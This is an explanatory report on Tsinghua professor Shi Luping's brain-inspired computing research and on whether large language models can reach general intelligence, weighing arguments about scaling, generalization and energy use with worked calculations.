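# Shi Luping on large language models and brain-inspired computing as a route to general intelligence

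## Shi Luping's research and the record of his public statements

Shi Luping (施路平) is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on brain-inspired computing (类脑计算), the design of chips, software and algorithms based on principles taken from the brain. He founded Tsinghua's Center for Brain Inspired Computing Research in 2014 and led the teams that developed Tianjic and Tianmouc, two chips featured on the cover of *Nature*. The work's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Most Western companies with the same aim pursue it through large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Researchers in China and elsewhere disagree about whether such models can achieve AGI alone, and brain-inspired computing is one of the alternatives.

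### From optical storage to brain-inspired chips

Shi worked on data storage before he turned to brain-inspired computing. According to his official Tsinghua University profile, *Shi Luping*, he studied experimental physics and then crystal materials at Shandong University, and received his doctorate from the University of Cologne in 1992. After short posts at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany and at City University of Hong Kong, he worked at the Data Storage Institute in Singapore from August 1996 to March 2013. There he directed laboratories for optical media, for non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and for "artificial cognitive memory".

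Shi joined Tsinghua in March 2013 as director of a national engineering research center for optical memory. In September 2014, seven of the university's schools, departments and institutes, in fields from neuroscience to precision instruments, jointly set up the brain-inspired computing center (CBICR). Its stated purpose is to combine human-brain and computer intelligence in support of AGI.

Tsinghua University's *Research survey* covers the group's output year by year. Tianjic, a chip featured on the cover of *Nature* in 2019, runs two different kinds of neural network side by side. Tianmouc, a vision chip featured on the cover in May 2024, is modeled on the retina and divides image processing between two complementary pathways.

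### The terms of the argument

A large language model (大模型, literally "large model") is a neural network with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) or more, trained mainly to predict text and then tuned for use. The training text is cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, trace the design to 2017, when Google engineers proposed the transformer, a network that learns which earlier tokens matter for predicting the next one. Developers have since improved these models largely by scaling them, adding parameters, data and computation.

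AGI is harder to define, especially in Chinese. Hannas and colleagues, who write for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, define it as AI that equals or exceeds most human cognitive skills across a wide range of tasks, including continual learning and planning. The standard Chinese term is 通用人工智能, which translators render as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of an article on the Beijing researcher Zhu Songchun, uses the last of these. A second term, 人工通用智能, follows the English word order.

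The translation of 通用人工智能 can change what readers think a critic of large models is denying. A chatbot that drafts contracts and repairs code is already general-purpose in the ordinary sense, but it may still lack abilities that a human-level mind needs, such as learning continually from experience. A scientist who doubts that large models lead to 通用人工智能 may accept that they are general-purpose and doubt only that they lead to a human-level mind.

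In the von Neumann architecture, the standard computer design, memory and processor are separate and data must move between them. 光明日报 (Guangming Daily), in *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), a news report on a new chip from Peking University, explains the drawback by comparing the processor to an office clerk and the memory to filing cabinets. For every sum, the clerk has to get up, fetch the figures and walk back, so much of the working day is spent walking. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. One remedy is to build memory cells that also compute, but cells made for storage compute imprecisely unless the designer can closely control their physics. Tsinghua's survey lists breaking the limits of this architecture as an aim of Shi's team, and Shi, who spent sixteen years working on memory devices, approaches the problem from the memory side.

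The two kinds of network that Tianjic combines differ in what a single unit does. In an artificial neural network (ANN), each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result as a continuous number. A biological neuron receives current and sends out brief pulses. Bi Zedong (毕则栋, 2020), in *人工智能和脑科学的比较与未来*, a lecture comparing AI with brain science, explains that the usual artificial unit discards the neuron's behavior over time and keeps only the relation between input current *I* and firing rate *r*, written *r* = *f*(*I*). Large language models consist of units of this kind. Li Guoqi, who builds brain-inspired language models at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls them "point neurons" (点神经元) in an interview with Zhao Guangli (赵广立, 2026), in *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, because they reduce a complicated cell to a point.

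According to the universal approximation theorem, which Bi cites, a network with enough of these simplified nonlinear units can approximate practically any function from inputs to outputs. The case for more lifelike units therefore has to rest on something other than what ANNs can represent in principle, such as how much data they need to learn the right answers or how much energy they use.

In a spiking neural network (SNN), units keep a state over time and send a brief signal only when that state crosses a threshold. Take a unit that retains half its state from one step to the next, receives an input of 0.6 at every step and fires when its state reaches 1. Its state at step *t* is

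*V*(*t*) = 0.5 × *V*(*t* − 1) + 0.6

and it starts from zero. At step one the state is 0.6. At step two it is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, still short of the threshold. At step three it is 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, and the unit fires. If firing resets the state to zero, the cycle begins again and the next spike comes at step six. A simple ANN unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged outputs 0.6 at every step, and would do so however long the input lasted.

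The spiking unit fires in only one step out of three, and designers hope to save energy in the other two. It is also sensitive to timing. Two inputs of 0.7 in successive steps take the state to 0.7 and then to 1.05, so the unit fires. With two empty steps between them, the state decays to 0.175 before the second input arrives and then reaches only about 0.79, so the unit does not fire, although the total input is the same.

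This all-or-nothing behavior makes SNNs hard to train. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the network's error. In a spiking unit, a slight change usually has no effect unless it moves the unit across its threshold, where the output changes suddenly. According to the Tsinghua survey, Shi's team proposed spatio-temporal backpropagation in 2018, a method that lets researchers train deep SNNs with backpropagation despite this problem. Shi's design principle, the hybrid architecture, is to run ANNs and SNNs together on one platform.

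### What Shi has said, and when

Shi's chips are much better documented than his views on large language models. Searches found no talk or interview in Chinese or English from after November 2022 in which he discusses these models. Such remarks may well exist, most likely in talks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai or the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, or in press coverage of his recent awards.

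Shi's fullest dated statement predates ChatGPT. Wang and Zhao (2021), in *China's brain-inspired computing team explores uncharted AI territory*, visited his laboratory for the state news agency Xinhua and published a feature in English in October 2021. Its direct quotations and the reporters' summary deserve different weight. In the quotations, Shi calls a system with "one solution for only one scenario" narrow AI, and expects it to struggle with uncertain, changing problems when data are scarce. He recommends general AI with human characteristics as "one of the best ways" to handle such problems, which leaves room for other ways. He also gives a reason to think that silicon can support general intelligence as carbon does. The passage dividing AGI research into a computer-science route and a brain-science route is in the reporters' words, though discussions of his work often use that division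 as their frame.

The record after 2022 consists of notices, papers and biographies. The center's news list, kept under its Chinese name, 清华大学类脑计算研究中心, records the Tianmouc paper in May 2024 and an award for the chip at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 19 November that year. Tsinghua University's *2024 2nd Zu Chongzhi Award for Frontier AI Innovation Unveiled* (2026) reports a prize that his team won in July 2025 for its work on brain-inspired computing and perception chips. The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology's *Luping Shi* is a 2026 conference biography written for a brain-inspired intelligence forum that was part of the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai.

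| Date | Occasion | Kind of source | Shi's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Xinhua reporters visit his laboratory | Wang and Zhao: feature with interview, in English | Quotations on narrow and general AI |
| May 2024 | *Nature* publishes the Tianmouc paper | 清华大学类脑计算研究中心: notice of a team paper | None |
| November 2024 | World Internet Conference award | 清华大学类脑计算研究中心: notice | None |
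| 2025 | IEEE conference on electron devices | Tsinghua University: entry for a paper with two co-authors, in English | Title only |
| July 2025 | Zu Chongzhi Award | Tsinghua University: notice | None |
| 2026 | Forum on brain-inspired intelligence, Shanghai | University of Shanghai for Science and Technology: biography | None |

The record of Shi's own statements is thin, and other scientists' views do not establish his. Hannas and colleagues collected criticisms of large models from ten or so leading Chinese scientists, but they do not quote Shi. Two of those scientists, Tang Jie and Zhang Yaqin, also work at Tsinghua, and a third, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, bases his own approach to general AI on spiking networks. Shi may agree with much of the criticism, but the critics differ among themselves. Tang expects scaling to go a good deal further, while Zhu Songchun holds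 that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI at all, and the survey gives no evidence of which view is closer to Shi's.

It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT changed his mind, though his institutional aims have stayed the same. The Tsinghua survey, which runs to 2025, still pairs AGI with escape from the von Neumann design, much as Shi paired AGI with brain-inspired hardware in his 2021 interview. *Dual Driven Approaches for General-Purpose Brain Inspired Computing*, his 2025 conference paper, has a title that suggests the same aim. University web pages are weak evidence of what a person thinks, since people don't usually update them to record doubts. His group has also worked on chatbots. His profile lists a 2025 paper, with Shi as last author, on a chatbot for teaching the liberal arts. It uses retrieval augmentation, which supplies a language model with relevant documents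 before it answers. Someone could build such a tool and still think language models will fall short of general intelligence.

Another reason not to apply Shi's 2021 remarks unchanged to large language models is that he was objecting to systems built for one scenario each. A single large language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions on almost any subject, so that objection does not apply to it, though his complaint about uncertain problems and scarce data still could.

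Xinhua quoted Shi in English as speaking of "general AI" and "general intelligence", so it is unclear which Chinese term he prefers and how capable he thinks a system must be for the term to apply. Searches found no statement by Shi on AI safety or on keeping AI under human control.

### His stake in the outcome

Shi stands to benefit professionally if brain-inspired computing proves necessary. He directs a center dedicated to developing it, and his prizes are for work in the field. The Shanghai biography also names him as chairman of the Brain-Inspired Intelligence Industry Innovation Alliance. This is probably the alliance that, according to Xiong Yi (熊乙, 2026) in *顶尖学者齐聚长阳创谷，共探“下一代AI路径与类脑智能*, was founded in April 2025 at an innovation park in Shanghai's Yangpu district, although Xiong does not name its chairman. The same article covers a July 2026 meeting at the park, where a panel debated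 whether brain-inspired intelligence could open the "second half" of AI by raising efficiency instead of adding resources. The article does not list Shi among the speakers.

The alliance's field receives public money, and arguments that AGI needs brain-inspired hardware help to justify that spending. The district government's plan for the industry, 杨浦区人民政府办公室's *杨浦区关于促进类脑智能产业发展的实施方案* (2025), includes forming an alliance of this kind among its near-term goals and gathering 10 to 15 leading brain-inspired intelligence companies as a longer-term goal. In July 2026 the same office, in *杨浦区关于促进类脑智能产业发展的若干措施* (2026), offered qualifying companies and technical teams subsidies of 30% of their research spending in the first year, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, up to 2 million yuan a year.

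It is harder to establish whether Shi has a commercial interest, and whether he holds shares or a post in a chip company remains unconfirmed. Wang and Zhao mention that a brain-inspired chip had reached the market by 2021 but do not name the company that sells it. The Shanghai biography lists uses of products based on Tianjic and Tianmouc, from brain simulation to smart cities, but does not name a company either. The other side of the dispute also has commercial interests, and they are larger. Hannas and colleagues complain that companies with money in large language models drown out the debate in the West.

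## What Shi says large models lack: scaling and generalization

Shi's known statements do not cover scaling or the strengths and limits of large language models. The closest is his October 2021 complaint that systems built for a single scenario struggle with uncertain, changing problems when data are scarce.

Other researchers in his field do make an argument about scaling, and it would support his program if it held. It has three premises:

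1. Large models improve by scaling.
2. Scaling leaves certain abilities out, however far developers take it.
3. General intelligence needs those abilities.

If all three premises are true, scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. Li Guoqi, who builds brain-inspired language models, gave a version of the second premise when he told Zhao Guangli that scaling brings great ability but leaves bottlenecks in memory, reasoning, continual learning and generality. A forum report, *Toward the Co-evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science*, gives a similar list and adds causal reasoning and generalization across tasks. Shi's 2021 remark resembles the second and third premises, but he was speaking of narrow systems.

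The third premise depends on what "general" means. Hannas and colleagues include continual learning and skill transfer in their definition of general AI, which makes the premise true by definition. LiGuojie notes in *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (2025) that the term has several meanings. Under one, a general system can solve every problem that people can solve. Under a much weaker one, it accepts and tries to solve any problem within the range of its senses, which today's chatbots arguably do already. Shi spoke in 2021 of general AI "with human characteristics", which suggests a standard closer to the stronger meaning.

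### What a limit on scaling can mean

People who say that scaling has limits may mean that each gain requires more resources than the last, that progress will stop, that electricity or data will run out, or that some abilities will not appear however large the model. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

The claim about rising cost has a mathematical form. Researchers measure a language model's errors by its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Loss tends to fall with computation along a curve of this kind:

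*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *a* · *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is the computation spent on training. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, partly because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The constants *a* and *α* come from fitting the curve to measurements. The second term, called the reducible loss, is the part that more computation can remove.

Suppose *α* is 0.05, about the value that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for computation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Ten times the computation then leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the reducible loss. A hundred times leaves 79%, and a thousand times leaves 71%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the computation, or roughly a million times.

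Each gain on this curve takes more resources than the last, but the curve never stops falling. A small fall in loss can also make a large difference to what a model can do. On a ten-step task where every step must be right, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds in 11% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly if only completed tasks are counted, even though accuracy on each step improved steadily. Hannas and colleagues cite research that explains reported "emergent" abilities this way, as products of the chosen measure, and they take it as a reason to doubt that scaling brings new kinds of behavior.

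By the same arithmetic, a score near zero doesn't show that an ability will never appear, which is a problem for critics of scaling. Hannas and colleagues themselves cite researchers who found GPT-3.5 deficient at "theory of mind" tasks, which involve reasoning about what other people believe, and the larger GPT-4 did better. But they also cite some studies in which wrong or invented answers became more likely as models grew more complex.

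Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote at the end of 2024 that scaling might have reached its limit, since gains from pretraining, the initial training on text, were slowing. But he compared scaling to Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. People had announced the end of Moore's law for years while companies kept finding ways to extend it, and he thought large models might also keep growing for some years.

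AI systems continued to improve after Shi wrote. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, Google DeepMind's specialized systems earned 28 of 42 points in 2024, after people translated the problems into a formal language. In July 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose language model, worked from the problems as written and earned 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind reported the result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). We can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from larger models, because the company also changed how it trained the model.

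The claim that inputs will run out applies to data as well as power. Li Guojie reported that some experts expected high-quality language data for training to be exhausted by 2026, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had warned that usable new data were nearly gone. Li thought synthetic data, which AI systems generate, was a promising substitute, but he compared its danger to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. Zhang Xu, a neuroscientist interviewed in 央广网's *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (2026), still describes AI as held back by its dependence on massive data and on graphics processors that use a lot of power.

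Shi's known statements do not commit him to any of these claims. When he spoke of scarce data in 2021, he meant that a system may have few examples of the problem it is trying to solve, which could happen even if text were unlimited. Applied to large models, his remark is closest to the claim that they will lack some abilities, and the ability in question would be generalization.

### Three kinds of generalization

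Generalization means performing well on cases unlike those in training, and they can differ in several ways. A translation system that handles a sentence it has never seen is generalizing to a new example of a known task. Learning a new task from a few examples is harder. A user might show a model three invoices in an unfamiliar format, each with the entries she wants from it, and ask for the entries from a fourth. Language models can often do this from the prompt alone, with no change to their parameters. Continuing to learn in a changing physical world is harder still. A robot whose gripper wears down would have to notice the wear, adjust its grasp, remember the adjustment next month and keep its other skills.

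Shi's comments on uncertain, changing problems and scarce data fit both learning from few examples and continued learning. His team's projects focus more on continued learning in the physical world. According to Tsinghua University's survey, the team proposed a method in 2018 that lets a chip keep learning while in use, tested Tianjic on a self-driving bicycle in 2019, and was supplying hardware for robots and autonomous driving by 2025. These projects suggest what the team wants to build, but they are only indirect evidence of what Shi thinks language models cannot do.

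Large models do well on new examples of known tasks. Hannas and colleagues raise the worry that high scores on standardized tests reflect pattern matching more than new strategies. Olympiad problems are a good check on this because the organizers choose new ones each year, so a model cannot have memorized their solutions. Gemini's gold-medal score is therefore evidence against the idea that large models only repeat their training data. It is weaker evidence that they can learn a new kind of task, because the contest has a familiar style and a stock of methods that contestants practice.

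François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning from few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids linked by an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 75.7% of a set of unpublished puzzles. GPT-4o had solved about 5%. OpenAI had included public ARC-AGI puzzles in o3's training, so the format was familiar even though the rules were new. Chollet's team has since released harder versions.

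The jump from GPT-4o to o3 weakens the second premise, that scaling will *never* supply the missing abilities. GPT-4o's score looked like evidence of a missing ability, but within a year o3 scored about fifteen times as high. However, OpenAI had also trained o3 to reason at length, so a defender of the premise could reply that something other than scale supplied the ability.

Continued learning in the physical world takes more than skilled movement, since a robot can move skillfully without learning anything lasting from the experience. Hannas and colleagues list the difficulty of adding knowledge as a known weakness of large models. A model can use new information that fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, but developers cannot easily add lasting knowledge without retraining the model. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network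 loses old skills as it learns new ones. Olympiad problems and ARC-AGI puzzles do not test for continued learning, because a model can solve them without retaining anything.

### Gains from outside pretraining

The first premise, that large models improve by scaling, has become more complicated since researchers fitted the early curves, which describe pretraining. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, has each attempt scored and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They also let models reason for longer before answering and give them tools such as calculators, search engines and programs that run code. Li Guojie had already noted in his review that the computation a model uses while answering can also be scaled. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore not settle whether systems built on large models can reach general intelligence.

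Longer reasoning also takes increasing amounts of computation. In Chollet's test, o3 raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%, roughly halving its failures, by using about 172 times as much computation. Tools can help with much less computation. Hannas and colleagues accept that outside programs seem able to correct language models' weakness in basic arithmetic, and they observe that a set of specialized parts would be more like the brain than a single network.

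Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the attempts. Lean, a proof checker, can check each step of a mathematical proof, but no comparable program can tell whether a research idea is fruitful or whether a report has found the point that matters. Models may therefore improve faster at mathematics than at open-ended research. If so, more computation will help less with open-ended research until developers find a good way to score it, and the training signal would be a bigger obstacle than the size or design of the network.

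Continued learning is harder to classify. An AI agent can write notes on its mistakes and read them the next day, while its parameters stay the same. Some researchers would call that learning, others a workaround. In 2021 Shi was talking about how well a system copes with changing problems, and by that standard the notes would count as learning if they helped the agent do that.

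## The energy argument

In his known statements, Shi does not compare the power use of large models with that of the brain, or give a figure for either. The closest he comes is in *The development of general-purpose brain-inspired computing* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a review article on which he is the last of six authors. It describes the field as drawing on neuroscience "to develop more efficient computing systems". A researcher can have that aim without believing that large models use too much energy to reach general intelligence.

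Some of Shi's colleagues in the field go further. Their argument, set out in full, has four premises:

1. Large models use far more energy than a brain.
2. The cause is their architecture.
3. Brain-like designs would close the gap at equal ability.
4. Energy use bars the present route from general intelligence.

### Comparing a brain with a model

The neuroscientist Zhang Xu gave the starkest comparison in a September 2026 interview with 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), which 央广网 republished. He said a human brain has 86 billion neurons and runs on 20 watts, while an AI system "of the same scale" (相同规模) draws 8 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. He gave no source and did not explain what the 8 megawatts covers. In a lecture on spiking networks, Li Guoqi put large models at a much lower 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's power, according to an attendee's notes.

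The two figures, 8 megawatts and 300 kilowatts, differ by a factor of 27, so Zhang and Li are probably counting different things. If a graphics processor (GPU) draws 700 watts, 8 megawatts would run about 11,000 GPUs and 300 kilowatts about 430. Both are clusters, which train a model or serve many people at once, whereas a brain serves one person.

It is also unclear what Zhang meant by "the same scale". A model's parameters correspond more closely to synapses, the connections between neurons, than to neurons. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research says each neuron has several thousand synapses. At 3,000 each, a brain has about 260 trillion, nearly 400 times the 671 billion parameters of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so by that count a model of DeepSeek's size is not on the brain's scale. Zhang may instead have meant a computer that simulates 86 billion neurons, but that would tell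 us little about chatbots.

Total energy use is easier to compare than power. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours for the chips alone, as much as some 6,000 brains use in 20 years. But Meta trained the model once, and any number of people can use copies of it. Spread over 100 million users, the training energy is about 216 watt-hours per person, which a brain uses in about eleven hours.

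Training also accounts for only part of the energy that models use. David Patterson, a computer scientist who shared the 2017 Turing Award, told the World AI Conference in 2023 that most companies use more energy running neural networks than training them, as Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) reported. In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours. This figure includes idle machines and cooling but not training. A brain uses that much in about 43 seconds. Someone who spends ten minutes writing a reply uses 3.3 watt-hours in the brain alone, roughly fourteen times as much as the prompt.

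At Google's rate, Zhang's 8 megawatts would power about 33 million prompts an hour. The model compares less favorably with the brain on long jobs. An AI agent that needs the equivalent of a thousand median prompts to fix a program uses 240 watt-hours, as much energy as a brain uses in twelve hours, and a good programmer might fix the program in less time.

Engineers often compare efficiency per operation instead, in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). Slides from the brain-inspired computing company 循忆星海 (2026) give Nvidia's A100 chip 1.5 TOPS/W and the brain about 10,000. TianjicX, a chip from Shi's team, peaks at 3.2 TOPS/W, according to 清华大学类脑计算研究中心. The brain's figure depends heavily on what counts as an operation. If each of 260 trillion synapses passes one signal a second and each signal counts as one operation, a 20-watt brain would reach 13 TOPS/W, only about nine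 times the A100's figure. Each signal may do the work of more than one operation, but nobody knows how many.

The first premise therefore holds for training and for the power of a whole data center. For a short written answer it is false.

### Where the energy goes

The second premise is that architecture is the cause, and the feature usually cited is the von Neumann separation of memory and processor. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to produce each token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, the hardware must move 14 gigabytes from memory to the processor for every token, then do one multiplication and one addition with each parameter. According to the 循忆星海 slides, moving data within a chip takes more than a hundred times as much time and power as computing. Li Zhaoshi, who heads AI research at the Chinese GPU maker MetaX (沐曦), made a more cautious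 claim at the World Robot Conference in August 2026. He told a panel that moving data uses a considerable part of a GPU's power, according to 雷峰网's *WRC2026*.

Operators can spread the energy used to move data across many users. If a server answers 100 users together, it fetches each parameter once and uses it 100 times, so the data movement per user falls to about a hundredth. This works in a data center with many customers, but a robot running its own model has no other users to share the fetches with.

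Engineers can also shorten the distance data travels by placing memory beside the processor or computing inside the memory itself. The IEEE Computer Society describes this as a feature of neuromorphic (brain-inspired) systems. Zhang Xu argues that stacking and packaging conventional chips more tightly saves only a little energy and that the architecture has to change. But a chip with memory next to its processors can run an ordinary artificial neural network (ANN), so the energy used to move data is a reason to build new hardware, though not necessarily to use spikes.

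Another source of waste is dense activation, in which every unit in a network takes part in every calculation, whether or not it is useful. The Tsinghua institute says this makes large models much less efficient than the brain, and recommends sparsely activated networks. Developers of ordinary models have already moved in that direction with mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

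Spiking neural networks (SNNs) take sparsity down to the single unit, and they save energy in two ways. A unit that does not fire sends nothing, so the units it feeds have nothing to add up. When it does fire, the signal is simply 1, so the receiving unit adds the connection's weight without multiplying. A rough formula for the arithmetic of an SNN relative to an ANN with the same connections is

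*E*(SNN) / *E*(ANN) = *r* × *T* × *c*

where *r* is the share of units that fire in a step, *T* is the number of steps the SNN needs for one result, and *c* is the energy of an addition divided by that of a multiplication plus an addition. Suppose *c* is 0.2. If 10% of units fire in each of four steps, the SNN uses 0.1 × 4 × 0.2 = 8% of the ANN's energy. If half the units fire in each of ten steps, the ratio is 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1, and the saving has vanished. Designers therefore have to keep firing rates low and the number of steps small, but too few spikes can carry too little information for accurate results.

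The formula leaves out memory. A spiking unit has to store its state and update it as it decays, and each spike makes the chip look up the weights of the connections it travels along. Biological neurons also use energy when they aren't firing. The Caixin blogger guoruidong notes that about half the brain's energy goes to the pumps that maintain the voltage across neurons' membranes.

The saving also depends on hardware that can skip the silent units. GPUs are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers in lockstep. Unless the zeros from silent units fall in patterns the GPU can exploit, it multiplies by them anyway, so a network that is 90% silent may take about as long to run as one with most of its units active. This is why Li Zhaoshi divides the work by type of signal. A robot's touch sensors produce no signal most of the time, which suits event-driven chips, while slow, complex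 reasoning involves dense calculation that he would leave to conventional digital chips.

### The SpikingBrain models

Li Guoqi's group has run the best test so far of the third premise, that brain-like designs can match large models while using less energy. *SpikingBrain* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents two language models, called 瞬悉 1.0 in Chinese: one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 76 billion. The group trained both on MetaX GPUs, which are conventional processors built for dense arithmetic. The cluster had 512 cards, according to Zhao Guangli.

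Pan and colleagues converted existing language models by replacing parts of the design and then training further on about 150 billion tokens. They report results comparable to open-source transformer models. This is good evidence that a network can take on spike-like signals and keep most of its ability. However, much of that ability came from the original models' ordinary dense training, so a full energy account would have to include the energy used for that training.

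In the most striking result, the 7-billion-parameter model, SpikingBrain-7B, produces its first token more than 100 times faster than a conventional model when given an input of 4 million tokens. Most of this speedup comes from linear attention rather than spikes, and developers can build linear attention into an ordinary ANN too. Standard attention in a transformer compares every token with every earlier one, which for 4 million tokens means about 8 trillion pairs. Linear attention condenses the text so far into a summary of fixed size and updates it token by token. Doubling the length of the text therefore only doubles the work, instead of quadrupling it as in standard attention. The advantage would be much smaller on a short question.

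The energy figure is an estimate. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the group's paper on its second model, reports a "theoretical" energy reduction of more than 40 times for the first 7-billion-parameter model, compared with multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers. The group calculated this from the kind and number of operations, assuming a chip could skip operations where the signal was zero. Pan and colleagues found that about 69% of the signals were zero, but the GPUs that ran the models were not designed to take advantage of this. The 16-bit baseline also makes the reduction look larger, because many companies already run models on 8-bit or smaller numbers, which take less energy to multiply. News coverage did not clearly separate the estimate from a measured saving. Dou (2025), in *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*, wrote that the model "promises more energy-efficient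 reasoning" than mainstream systems.

The second version, 瞬悉 2.0, cut the cost of training to a tenth, according to Zhao. At 4 million tokens, it produces its first token more than ten times faster, with an accuracy loss below 0.7%, and Zhao reports that it performs as well as strong industry models. These figures don't include a measurement of electricity use.

A fair test would run SpikingBrain on a chip made for spikes and an ordinary model of equal quality on a good GPU, then measure the power each draws. Li's group is working toward such a chip. He told Zhao that the hardest part of the work is knowing the direction has value while having to admit that it is "still far from" really succeeding. UC San Diego's *Scaling up Neuromorphic Computing for More Efficient and Effective AI* summarizes a January 2025 *Nature* review by 23 researchers, which concluded that neuromorphic computing must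 also scale up to compete with current methods. The third premise is plausible for some tasks but unproven for models as capable as the best conventional ones.

### Whether energy limits ability

If all of that goes well and a brain-inspired chip runs a language model on a fortieth of the power, the model would give the same answers at lower cost. High energy use can limit who is able to run a system without limiting what the system can do. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Zhang's 8 megawatts would cost about $7 million a year. A hospital or a small laboratory could not pay that, but a large technology company easily could, and the expense would not affect whether the system was generally intelligent.

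More energy-efficient computation can raise ability indirectly, since a developer with a fixed supply of power could train a larger model or let it reason for longer. But this benefit depends on scaling, which has diminishing returns. The argument is therefore awkward for anyone who thinks scaling cannot produce general intelligence, because on that view no amount of computation would be enough, however little energy it used.

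The better reply is that the power supply is physically limited, however much money a developer has. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, describe the electricity and water use of AI facilities as vast and growing. Jason Williamson, a data scientist quoted in the University of Virginia's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?*, warns that each model trained or used at scale "pushes the grid closer to its breaking point". If general intelligence needed a thousand times the power of today's largest clusters, developers might be unable to build it for decades. But nobody knows how much power it needs, and chips and algorithms are becoming more efficient without copying the brain.

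At the World Robot Conference, Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked whether the world could afford the electricity for today's way of computing if it had 1 to 10 billion humanoid robots. A billion robots, each with a 500-watt computer running constantly, would draw 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's average electricity use. Ten billion would need more than the world now generates. If each computer drew 20 watts, the totals would be 20 and 200 gigawatts.

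Batteries would constrain even a single robot. Without counting the energy needed for movement, a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run a 500-watt computer for four hours or a 20-watt computer for 100 hours. A robot can send difficult problems to a data center, but it can't wait for a reply when it needs to catch its balance. Small spiking networks already do some jobs of this kind. The blogger guoruidong describes one with 28,000 neurons that steers a drone by sight on as little as 1 watt.

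Knoll's panel largely agreed that neuromorphic chips should first be used near the sensors, while conventional chips continue to handle complex reasoning. Yang Yuxin (杨宇欣), chief marketing officer of the chip company Black Sesame (黑芝麻智能), thought the realistic value of neuromorphic chips was in giving robots existing AI abilities at lower cost and with less power. He expected brain-inspired chips to reach acceptable performance and cost in three to five years, and fuller commercial use to take five to eight years because the software would mature more slowly.

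## Why Shi holds that general intelligence needs brain-inspired computing

When Shi's team published its Tianjic chip in 2019, it argued that AGI research follows two routes, one from computer science and one from neuroscience, which run on incompatible hardware. A platform that supported both would let researchers combine them. Shi's field needs such an argument to connect its chips with AGI, because lower power use would make AI cheaper but not more general.

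Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, wrote that this incompatibility was "retarding the development of AGI". As corresponding author, Shi stands behind the argument, although the wording is the team's. Tsinghua University's announcement of the chip, *Professor Luping Shi’s team published a cover paper in Nature*, describes joining the routes as "one of the most promising solutions towards AGI" and hardware for both as an "important cornerstone".

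Researchers on the computer-science route pick a task, define an error and adjust a network until the error is small. Large language models are this route's greatest success. The neuroscience route starts from what researchers know of the brain, and they build models that share some of its features, such as spikes and sensitivity to timing.

### What "needs" could mean

The claim that general intelligence needs brain-inspired computing could mean that nobody will ever build AGI without it. A weaker version is that AGI would arrive sooner or cost less with it. An even weaker version is that brain-inspired parts would be a useful complement to large models.

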